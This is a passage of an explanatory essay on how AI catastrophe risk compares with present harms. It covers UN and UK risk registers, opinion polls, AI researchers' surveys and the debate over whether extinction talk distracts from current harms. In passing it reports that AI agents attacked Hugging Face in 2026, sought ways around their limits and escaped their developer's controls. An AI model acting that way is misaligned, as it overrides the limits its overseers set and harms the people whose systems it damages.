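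Guterres used "existential" more loosely than philosophers do. Deepening inequality already harms people on an enormous scale, but it would be hard to argue that it threatens extinction by itself. Climate change is both an existing harm and a source of much worse possible ones. His list therefore uses one word for two harms that are well under way and for a danger from AI that has not yet occurred in the form feared.

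A political reason for grouping them is that they require countries to cooperate. Guterres said that global cooperation on AI was indispensable, and that voluntary pauses in its development would not work if only a few countries took part. Climate policy faces the same difficulty, since a country that cuts its emissions bears the cost while others share the benefit. This reason applies less to inequality, because governments can do a great deal about it at home through taxes and public services, though poor countries also depend on decisions made elsewhere about debt, trade and aid.

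Guterres did not include hunger among the three threats, though it is among the worst effects of inequality. He spoke about human rights as a principle that governments must uphold, but did not list their loss as a threat. He also did not list authoritarian rule, which would be an awkward subject for the head of an organisation that includes most autocracies.

He also treated de-escalation in the Middle East as more urgent than anything he called existential, saying in the same briefing that it must be "priority one, priority two and priority three". He called for an immediate ceasefire in Ukraine too. A diplomat can reasonably put wars that are killing people this week first, even if he thinks another danger could eventually kill far more.

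### Britain's emergencies and slow-moving risks

The British government avoids some of these difficulties by keeping two lists. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines acute risks as discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. The guide's examples are climate change, the evolving impact of AI, and antimicrobial resistance, which makes infections harder to treat.

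The National Risk Register covers acute risks. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst case, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 to 5 and place its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent. They estimate likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two years for malicious acts, because such threats can change faster. They rate the impact of a pandemic caused by an unknown germ as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5 to 25 per cent.

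The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, describes the current evidence for each of 26 risks and how each risk might develop. Officials did not score the risks by probability and impact, explaining that such estimates work less well for problems that are so persistent and connected. They did not rank the risks either, so readers cannot tell whether the government considers AI or climate change worse, though both are on the list.

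AI appears in several British documents:

| Document | Where AI appears |
|---|---|
| National Risk Register, 2025 | As a chronic risk |
| Chronic Risks Analysis, July 2025 | As one of 26 chronic risks, with no mention of loss of control in its entry |
| Guide to the National Risk Register, July 2026 | As a chronic risk that can make acute ones worse, especially cyberattacks |
| AI risk register of the science and technology department | As a subject of its own, including loss-of-control scenarios |

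The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, child abuse images, job losses and an arms race between countries. Officials also warn that AI could help someone design a biological weapon. They come closest to discussing loss of control when they say that progress may outpace safety measures.

In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page of parliamentary questions, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's own AI risk register included these scenarios. He did not say whether the next national register would include them, or how likely the department thought they were.

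The UK Government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. Defence Online (2026) reported that the register contained seven new risks, none of which is a loss of control over AI. The new risks are cyberattacks on water systems, cyberattacks on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, a wider digital failure, interference in democracy, a breakdown in the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network.

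### Does "chronic" fit a loss of control?

"Chronic" describes many AI harms well. People may gradually lose jobs, trust less of what they read, or suffer from biased decisions without any single event that calls for an emergency response. The word also fits the slow kind of loss of control in the World Economic Forum's chapter, in which people hand over one decision after another until they have little influence left.

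The comparison with hunger, lost rights and authoritarian rule does not fit a sudden loss of control over AI. If AI agents began shutting down hospital computers and nobody could stop them, officials would need to respond immediately, as they would after a terrorist attack. The attack on Hugging Face was much smaller, and OpenAI stopped it, but it was also a discrete event that unfolded quickly.

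The government partly addresses this by requiring officials to show, whenever they update the register, how chronic risks could contribute to acute ones. Officials also prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as a loss of power. A hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm, a foreign government or an AI system has cut off its electricity.

Plans for a power cut would not help anyone find and stop an AI system that was still causing damage. Such a system also would not fit easily into the register's existing categories. A cyberattack normally involves a person who intends harm, and an accident normally does not adapt when people try to stop it. OpenAI's agents acted without human direction, yet they looked for ways around the limits placed on them. Officials would have to decide whether to treat the danger as a malicious threat and estimate it over two years, or as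 an accident and estimate it over five.

They would also need a likelihood. On average, the experts in the Delphi survey gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years from AI systems with dangerous capabilities. That would fall in the same likelihood band as the pandemic, though the experts' category was broader than loss of control and their figure was for the whole world. A sceptic would choose the lowest band. A reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely extremes, so an official who also doubted that AI would cause extinction might still plan for something smaller, such as AI agents disabling a bank's computers for a week.

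The government could put AI on both lists, much as it already does with disease by treating antimicrobial resistance as a chronic risk and a pandemic as an acute one. Job losses and disinformation could remain in the Chronic Risks Analysis, and a sudden loss of control over AI could have its own entry in the register. The evidence for that entry would be weaker than for the pandemic one, but officials would have a specific event to prepare for.

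### What the company on each list encourages people to compare

| List | AI's companions | Comparison it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Trade conflict, extreme weather, shortages, lost rights | Which risk will do the most damage by a given date? |
| Center for AI Safety | Pandemics, nuclear war | Which disasters could kill the most people? |
| Guterres | Climate change, inequality | Which problems need countries to act together? |
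| UK chronic risks | Climate change, antimicrobial resistance, an ageing population | Which slow changes should long-term policy address? |

The malnourished child from the first section almost disappears from these lists. The Center for AI Safety's sentence leaves her out, and Guterres's list includes her under inequality. In the Forum's survey, respondents could count her under shortages, poverty or war. British officials mention cuts to food aid in their Chronic Risks Analysis, but as evidence that international institutions are weakening, which they treat as a risk to the United Kingdom.

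Someone who compares AI with hunger has to ask whether money for AI safety should go to therapeutic food instead, a question that doesn't come up if they compare AI only with nuclear war. But they may then overlook that governments also pay to prevent disasters that have never happened. People could choose either comparison because it favours a conclusion they had already reached.

None of the four lists includes the cost of reducing each danger, so a donor could not use them to decide where another $100 million would do the most good.

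## How do the public and AI researchers weigh the two?

Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of ordinary people about the harms of AI, and the answers can look contradictory. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues.

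Polls like this one measure three things that are easy to confuse. Worry is how anxious people say they are about something. Belief is how likely they think a harm is. Salience is how high they rank an issue against others. A voter may worry about AI, believe it could kill everyone, and still choose a candidate based on food prices.

Jain's figures suggest that voters who thought extinction likely were only slightly more inclined than others to make AI a priority. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, and only about 2 per cent thought it likely and included AI. Roughly one in 14 of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. These fractions are approximate because of rounding, but the gap is small either way. The headline's "don't care" goes too far, because it would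 also cover a voter who ranked AI third.

### Worry

Worry about AI is widespread in the United States. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 per cent of 1,001 registered voters polled in December 2025 were extremely or very worried about AI, seven percentage points more than two years earlier.

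The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026) reports on a poll of Americans by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In the same poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast.

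So respondents rated preventing a possible future harm about as important as preventing one that some workers say they already feel. But they rated each goal separately and could call all of them very important. Most also gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. Only about half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. The ratings show which goals Americans care less about, but not whether someone would accept more job losses in return for better control of AI.

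People also rated dangers one at a time in a survey for the Elders, a group of former world leaders. In August 2024 the pollsters questioned 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports that 76 per cent saw climate change as a significant threat, compared with 71 per cent for pandemics and 60 per cent for AI. The survey did not cover hunger or dictatorship.

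Each year, Chapman University in California asks a national sample of Americans how afraid they are of dozens of things, including both everyday troubles and disasters. In the 2026 survey, with data from the spring, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they have for years, and another world war ranked second.

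No fear about AI had reached the top ten before, but that may be partly because some of the questions were new. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) lists the previous year's fears alphabetically, and the only one under artificial intelligence is that it will replace people at work, which frightened 49.2 per cent. If Chapman added the other two in 2026, their high ranks show that many people have these fears, but not that the fears have grown.

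### Belief that AI could end humanity

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent saw a moderate one. In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk.

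That total depends heavily on the word "moderate", which has no number attached. One person might mean a one-in-three chance and another one in a hundred. Without the moderate group the figure is 37 per cent, which is much closer to what other pollsters have found:

| Poll | Wording | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May and June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk of it | 37% |
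| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

It is tempting to read the table as a rise since the spring, but the questions differ, and The Argument surveyed only registered voters.

The October respondents also rated other dangers, and more of them saw those as high risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent for the loss of many jobs, 62 per cent for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54 per cent for greater inequality. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), misinformation, job losses and data privacy were the top concerns, and fewer people worried about threats to the economy or to civilisation. When Americans compare AI dangers, then, more of them pick the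 harms that have begun or seem close.

Opinion on what to do also depends on how the question is worded. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31 per cent wanted it to continue and 22 per cent did not know. In a CBS poll conducted the same week, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, while more wanted it to slow down. A pause can be short, so someone could consistently support a pause and oppose a permanent halt.

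### Salience

Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question is an unusually hard test for any new issue because interviewers don't read out a list of answers, so people mention AI only if it comes to mind.

Americans rarely name AI as the country's most important problem. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* figures for autumn 2026, 26 per cent named the government and 17 per cent inflation. Only 1 per cent gave an answer that Gallup counted under advances in computers and technology, the closest category to AI. This may miss some concern, since Gallup could count a worker who fears losing her job to AI under unemployment. Still, 1 per cent is very small given that a third of Americans say AI brings a high risk of extinction.

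Existing harms did not do much better. Elections and democracy got 4 per cent, and a combined category of poverty, hunger and homelessness got 3 per cent. Americans were mostly concerned about their leaders and the price of everyday goods. Gallup asked a similar question in 107 countries in 2025, and economic problems dominated there too.

In April 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 24,032 adults in 30 countries for *What Worries the World?* (2026). It showed them a list of topics and asked which three worried them most in their own country. Inflation came first with 33 per cent, followed by crime with 31 per cent. Unemployment tied with "poverty and inequality" at 28 per cent. Climate change came tenth with 13 per cent.

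AI was not among the 18 topics respondents could choose in April, so the survey cannot show that people care little about it. The list included coronavirus, which 2 per cent chose. Lost rights and authoritarian rule also had no entry of their own, and the nearest topic was the rise of extremism, at 10 per cent. Ipsos used the same question in August, when the headline findings again concerned inflation, crime, immigration and war.

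Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, had American voters weigh 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th. But AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, according to Gizmodo. The firm's report, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), connects AI with the belief that the economy is rigged for the elite.

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours new technology, argues that the survey used leading questions to test Democratic messages. ITIF accepts that people's anxiety about AI is real. Its criticism applies most to the results on which messages move voters, and less to the simple ranking of issues, which is consistent with what Gallup and Jain found.

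Voters may also give AI low priority in an election year because many of them don't trust either party more than the other on it. The Associated Press poll found that about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, according to Daily Sabah. These people have little reason to base their vote on AI, even if it frightens them.

### Asking about the world, and about the future

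Gallup and Ipsos ask about people's own countries, which lowers the ranking of any problem that mostly happens elsewhere. GlobeScan, a research consultancy, asked about global problems instead. In its survey across 33 markets, published in April 2026, people rated how serious each problem on a list was and then said which were most important to address.

Three problems scored high on both questions: war and conflict, climate change, and extreme poverty. GlobeScan's *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty Emerge as the Public’s Most Urgent Global Threats* also reports that all three ranked near the top in every region. War tended to lead in Europe, climate change in parts of Asia-Pacific, and extreme poverty in many African, Latin American and Middle Eastern markets. People saw other problems, such as bad governance and threats to public health, as serious but less often as urgent.

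So in the same month, climate change was in the top group for GlobeScan but only tenth for Ipsos. A Kenyan or a Canadian may consider it one of the world's worst problems but not one of the three worst at home. The same would apply to famine, which hardly any Canadian would list as a Canadian problem. GlobeScan's account does not mention AI, so it provides no evidence of how AI compares with extreme poverty.

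AI seems to rank higher among people's concerns when surveys ask about the future. In another survey, Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported in June 2026 that just over a third included the development of AI, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between countries. Many respondents said they were anxious about AI "taking control".

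| What people had to do | Who answered | How AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Choose top concerns for the next five years | People in 15 countries | Just over a third chose it |
| Name their two top issues | American registered voters | 6% named it |
| Name the country's most important problem today, with no list | American adults | 1% named advances in technology |
| Choose the three most worrying topics from a list of 18 | People in 30 countries | Not on the list |

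Asking about the next five years prompts people to think about what is changing, and AI is changing faster than crime or corruption. But these rows also differ in country, in how many answers people could give, and in whether people saw a list, which reminds them of issues they would not have thought of. AI ranked higher when the World Economic Forum asked about ten years instead of two, which is cleaner evidence that the time frame matters because only the period changed. A pollster could test this on the public by asking half a sample about "today" and the other half about "the next five years".

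The public in richer countries was also more pessimistic about AI. In the Public First survey, respondents in the United States and Canada were the most likely to expect AI to make society worse on balance, and Nigerians were the most optimistic. These answers are about AI's overall effect, so a Nigerian could expect great benefits and still fear a disaster.

### Would people give up relief to pay for prevention?

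These polls produced rankings, but none asked people to divide a fixed sum between feeding hungry children and making AI safer, which is the choice the donor faced in the earlier example. The closest to a forced choice was a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid development that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China. But both options were AI policies, and choosing careful development required no sacrifice that respondents could see.

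Researchers could easily ask survey respondents to divide an imaginary $100 of public money between therapeutic food, the defence of political prisoners and research on controlling AI. But the answers would be hard to interpret, because most people don't know what another dollar would achieve in any of the three.

### Is it because the danger feels far away?

Jain argues that salience is low because a danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives. As evidence, Jain points out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present.

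Psychological distance is a more general version of this idea. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that an event feels further away if it is later, in another place, happens to other people or is less likely, and that people think about distant events in more abstract terms. A loss of control over AI would be distant in time and likelihood for most people, while a current famine abroad is distant in place and affects strangers.

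The evidence for the theory is weaker than it once looked. Soderberg and colleagues (2015) pooled the existing experiments and found that distance made people's thinking moderately more abstract. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed that literature, correcting for journals' tendency to publish only positive results, and concluded that the effect was much smaller and the evidence for it much weaker.

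People may also think about a risk abstractly and still give it high priority. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) found that most people already think of climate change as happening now and near them, and that making it feel closer does not reliably make them do more about it. Climate researchers had long assumed that people neglect warming because it feels remote.

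In Chapman's 2025 survey, 52.3 per cent of Americans were afraid of biological warfare, but only 41.2 per cent were afraid of becoming seriously ill and 19.3 per cent of catching flu, so people did not fear the more immediate harms more there either. The psychologist Paul Slovic found decades ago that people judge a danger as greater when it is unfamiliar and fills them with dread. That could explain why AI ranks high among fears in Chapman's survey but low among the country's problems in Gallup's. If a harm's distance matters, it seems to reduce how readily people think of the harm more than how much they worry about it.

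### Do identified victims make the difference?

As the earlier section on moral claims described, people are more willing to help a victim they can identify. In the best-known experiment on this, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007, *Sympathy and callousness*) paid people $5 to fill in questionnaires, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. One group read about Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, and gave $2.38 on average. Another group read statistics about millions of hungry Africans and gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43.

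Researchers have since struggled to repeat the result. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the study with about 1,000 people, far more than the original, and found no effect of identifying the victim. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 earlier results and found a very small average effect. The effect was larger when people saw a photograph of a single child in poverty, roughly as in a charity advertisement.

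Even if the effect is real in those conditions, it does little to explain the polls. Only 3 per cent of Americans named poverty, hunger or homelessness as the country's main problem, although hunger has identifiable victims, while 17 per cent named inflation, which has none. People apparently rank a problem high when it affects their own household, which an identified stranger's hunger does not. The effect may matter more for charitable donations than for poll answers about national problems.

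### The effect of recent events

Recent events have the clearest influence on what people call a problem. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. A disaster in the news provides a vivid example, and people forget it as the coverage fades. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) found this pattern in American flood insurance. More households bought insurance after a flood, but over several years the number fell back to its old level, although the danger had not changed.

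The Ipsos survey shows a similar pattern for war. Across its 30 countries, worry about military conflict between nations rose four points to 10 per cent after the attacks on Israel in October 2023. It rose from 11 to 15 per cent when the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, and by seven points to 19 per cent in April 2026, after the new war with Iran began. In Britain the April rise was 18 points. Ipsos added the topic only in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so events can also affect which topics the survey includes.

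These jumps may be reasonable. A war is more dangerous once it has started, and this one had already pushed up prices. The polls show that opinion follows events, but not whether people are learning sensibly from those events or overreacting to them.

Events involving AI in 2026 included the attack on Hugging Face in July. When Politico conducted its poll in September, the news was full of warnings from current and former Anthropic employees and of a call by the company's chief executive to slow down. Belief in the danger was high that month, but none of the polls here measured it with the same question before and after these events, so the size of any effect is unknown.

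On Gallup's open question, technology remained at 1 per cent in the autumn. The attack hurt companies that most Americans had no dealings with, whereas the Iran war raised what they paid for fuel. Jain expects opinion to change quickly if AI does visible damage, and compares AI with abortion as an issue. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had done it. That is one example, chosen after the fact, and concern can also fall again, as it did after each flood.

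### What worries AI researchers most

The largest survey of AI researchers' worries appears to show that few of them put extinction first. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses collected from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team, based at University College London, published the results in March 2026.

The researchers emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI since 2020, and about 7.6 per cent responded. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" People answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories.

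| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

More researchers worried about exaggerated claims for AI than about extinction. Eight per cent of women mentioned bias, compared with 4 per cent of men. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI largely as a normal technology whose main dangers come from how people use it. They also conclude that policymakers should work on harms the public already worries about instead of speculating about future ones.

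The 3.4 per cent covers only one of five related categories. The team counted worries about alignment and control separately, although a system escaping control is the usual route to an existential catastrophe. Three smaller categories are also related: advanced AI (2.0 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent) and the disempowerment of humans (1.0 per cent). The five add up to 12 per cent, but one answer could be counted in up to three categories, so the share of answers in at least one of the five is between 4 and 12 per cent.

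Even 12 per cent is a small minority, and it would be only slightly larger than the share for malicious use alone. Some malicious uses, such as making a biological weapon, could also kill millions. But in the example the researchers printed for that category, the writer said they were not worried about a superintelligence going rogue and feared what people would do with much less capable systems.

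A larger difficulty is that respondents can name only one worry and are not asked for probabilities. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to spread misinformation could reasonably answer "misinformation", which would not reveal her estimate of the extinction risk.

Katja Grace and colleagues got very different results when they asked 2,778 AI researchers for probabilities in 2023. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's organisation focuses on existential risk, and that the question assumes researchers can foresee the future. Both objections are fair, and the forecasting record described earlier gives some support to the second. But the two surveys are compatible, because many researchers, like voters,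 seem to think a catastrophe is possible without making it their main concern.

The researchers and the British public also chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. But 87 per cent of the researchers thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in a 2023 survey.

The respondents may not be typical. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that people interested in such questions were more likely to respond, and 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, while companies build the most advanced systems. About half the sample thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, and they were more likely than the others to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent compared with 1 per cent).

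## Does attention to future AI catastrophe take attention from present harms?

The University College London team's advice to policymakers seems to assume that time spent on future harms leaves less time for present ones. Critics of the AI industry have likewise argued since 2023 that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention or resources from harms AI causes today, a claim called the distraction argument.

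In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, replied within days. DAIR (2023) objected that the letter was about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harm already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands.

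A *Nature* editorial made a similar case that June. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens calls to regulate them. Such talk also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's comparison of these warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand".

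Gebru was blunter at RightsCon, a digital rights conference, the same month. According to Ryan-Mosley (2023), in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, she called talk of existential risk a "diversion tactic" by people who had put billions of dollars into AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked "Whose extinction?" and said that AI was already harming marginalised people. Human Rights Watch's *Pandora's Box* (2023) had described some of those harms, including the case of Kenyan workers, some paid less than $2 an hour, who sifted toxic material to help train ChatGPT.

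Together, these complaints make a serious argument, and it doesn't require anyone to be lying about the danger of future AI. Ministers, legislators and journalists have limited time. A government that spends a year discussing AI systems that don't exist yet asks nothing of the companies selling products today, and those companies can support strict rules for the future without having to change anything now. The experts on future systems mostly work in the industry or with its money, so they are included in policy discussions, while a mother who has wrongly lost her childcare allowance is not.

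But companies can also gain from the opposite argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and dismissed many other concerns as speculative. Meta was building very advanced models at the time, and strict rules on such models would have cost it money. An executive's motives are therefore weak evidence about which camp is right.

### Four alleged effects

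Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation
- it lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks
- it leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI

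The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from today's real harms. Risto Uuk, the co-author from the Future of Life Institute, has a stake in the answer because DAIR was attacking that institute's letter.

The paper accepts that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But alarm about AI may not have caused that growth. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and alarmed people. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

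According to the paper, executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing risks down. Many academics and others without a financial interest also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Companies often have to talk about present failures too, as when Google's chief executive publicly called his company's biased image generator unacceptable. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which, if true, suggests the company did not want those risks widely discussed.

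The evidence on politicians came from 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. This evidence is now out of date, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk that September.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention is not always zero-sum. A scandal about one danger of a technology can make people look harder at its other dangers. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning a model's training data might reduce bias but do nothing to prevent a loss of control, and a laboratory has to decide which problem its engineers work on at a given time.

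These objections refute the claim that talk of extinction caused the AI boom or gave AI executives their power. They are less convincing against the claim that it takes officials' time away from present harms. A legislature that passed bills on deepfakes might have passed other bills too if nobody had mentioned extinction. Critics also don't need to show all four effects, since one large effect would be enough.

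### Three experiments on headlines

It is easier to test whether the public gets distracted. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

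The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across the three sets.

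Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each one, or to be capable of causing it. The researchers realised that this question mixed several ideas, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. The researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, and a few would look significant by chance, so they also applied a stricter statistical test that corrects for this.

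| What people rated | Scale | Study | Change in rating | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | No |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | No |
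| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | No |

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and most of the changes in concern were slight increases.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, as the distraction argument predicts. It just missed significance after the correction, and it disappeared in the larger third study. The third study's published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. However, that study included no Britons, so its results can't show whether the fall in the second study came from the British half of the sample.

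Hoes and Gilardi also found that people in every group thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes this as being "much more worried" about present risks. But participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same. Few people can believe that a biased hiring system would do as much damage as the end of humanity, so the impact scale probably did not measure how large participants thought each harm would be.

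Reading five headlines in a few minutes is weak exposure compared with the months of such coverage a newspaper reader saw in 2023, and the experiments cannot show what effect that coverage had. They also tested the opinions of ordinary people online, while critics worry mainly about ministers, funders and editors. Although a voter can easily worry about both kinds of harm, a regulator with 20 inspectors cannot assign all of them to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

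The three main outcomes also all concern AI, so they can't show whether fear of AI displaces concern about hunger or war. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan raised this competition between AI and other problems in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They pointed out that a pandemic was continuing, that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that catastrophic climate change had probably begun. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the version of the argument that concerns AI's own harms, both for individual opinion and for the campaigns that influence policy.

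### Jobs and children move people more than extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that extinction was the weakest of the six message themes it tested. Extinction ought to be a powerful message if fear of it crowds out all other concerns. The survey tested 18 short messages, three for each theme, on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person had to choose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. The average person saw each message three or four times.

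Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, with modest scores. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and all four treat extinction as a real danger. So they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail, although the result supports the campaign strategy they recommend. The test also measured only what people said would move them, without checking what they did. In separate focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the issue as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their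 own responsibility.

A low score also means only that these three messages scored lower than the others, and a better-written warning about extinction might have done better. In the mental health theme, one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average.

The test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and nobody appears to have repeated it since. The researchers argue that people respond to dangers that come easily to mind and that they can relate to their own lives. This gives mixed predictions about how people would respond now, because AI agents breaking into companies come to mind more easily than in 2025, but most people lost nothing in the attack. The researchers' Google search data show how much personal relevance matters. The Bletchley summit barely affected searches for "AI regulation", while reports in August 2025 that a 16-year-old had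 killed himself after talking to a chatbot increased them sharply.

So the order probably still holds, though the gap may have narrowed. In the October 2026 poll described earlier, about twice as many Americans saw a high risk to jobs as saw a high risk of extinction. A new test should include a message about AI agents that escaped their developer's controls, because it would be as concrete as a message about jobs but concern the larger danger.

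### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments' agendas test the distraction argument better than public opinion does, and the international AI summits leave a record of what each host thought worth discussing.

| Summit | Themes the hosts chose |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable advances and loss of control, with one session on risks to society |
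| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance |
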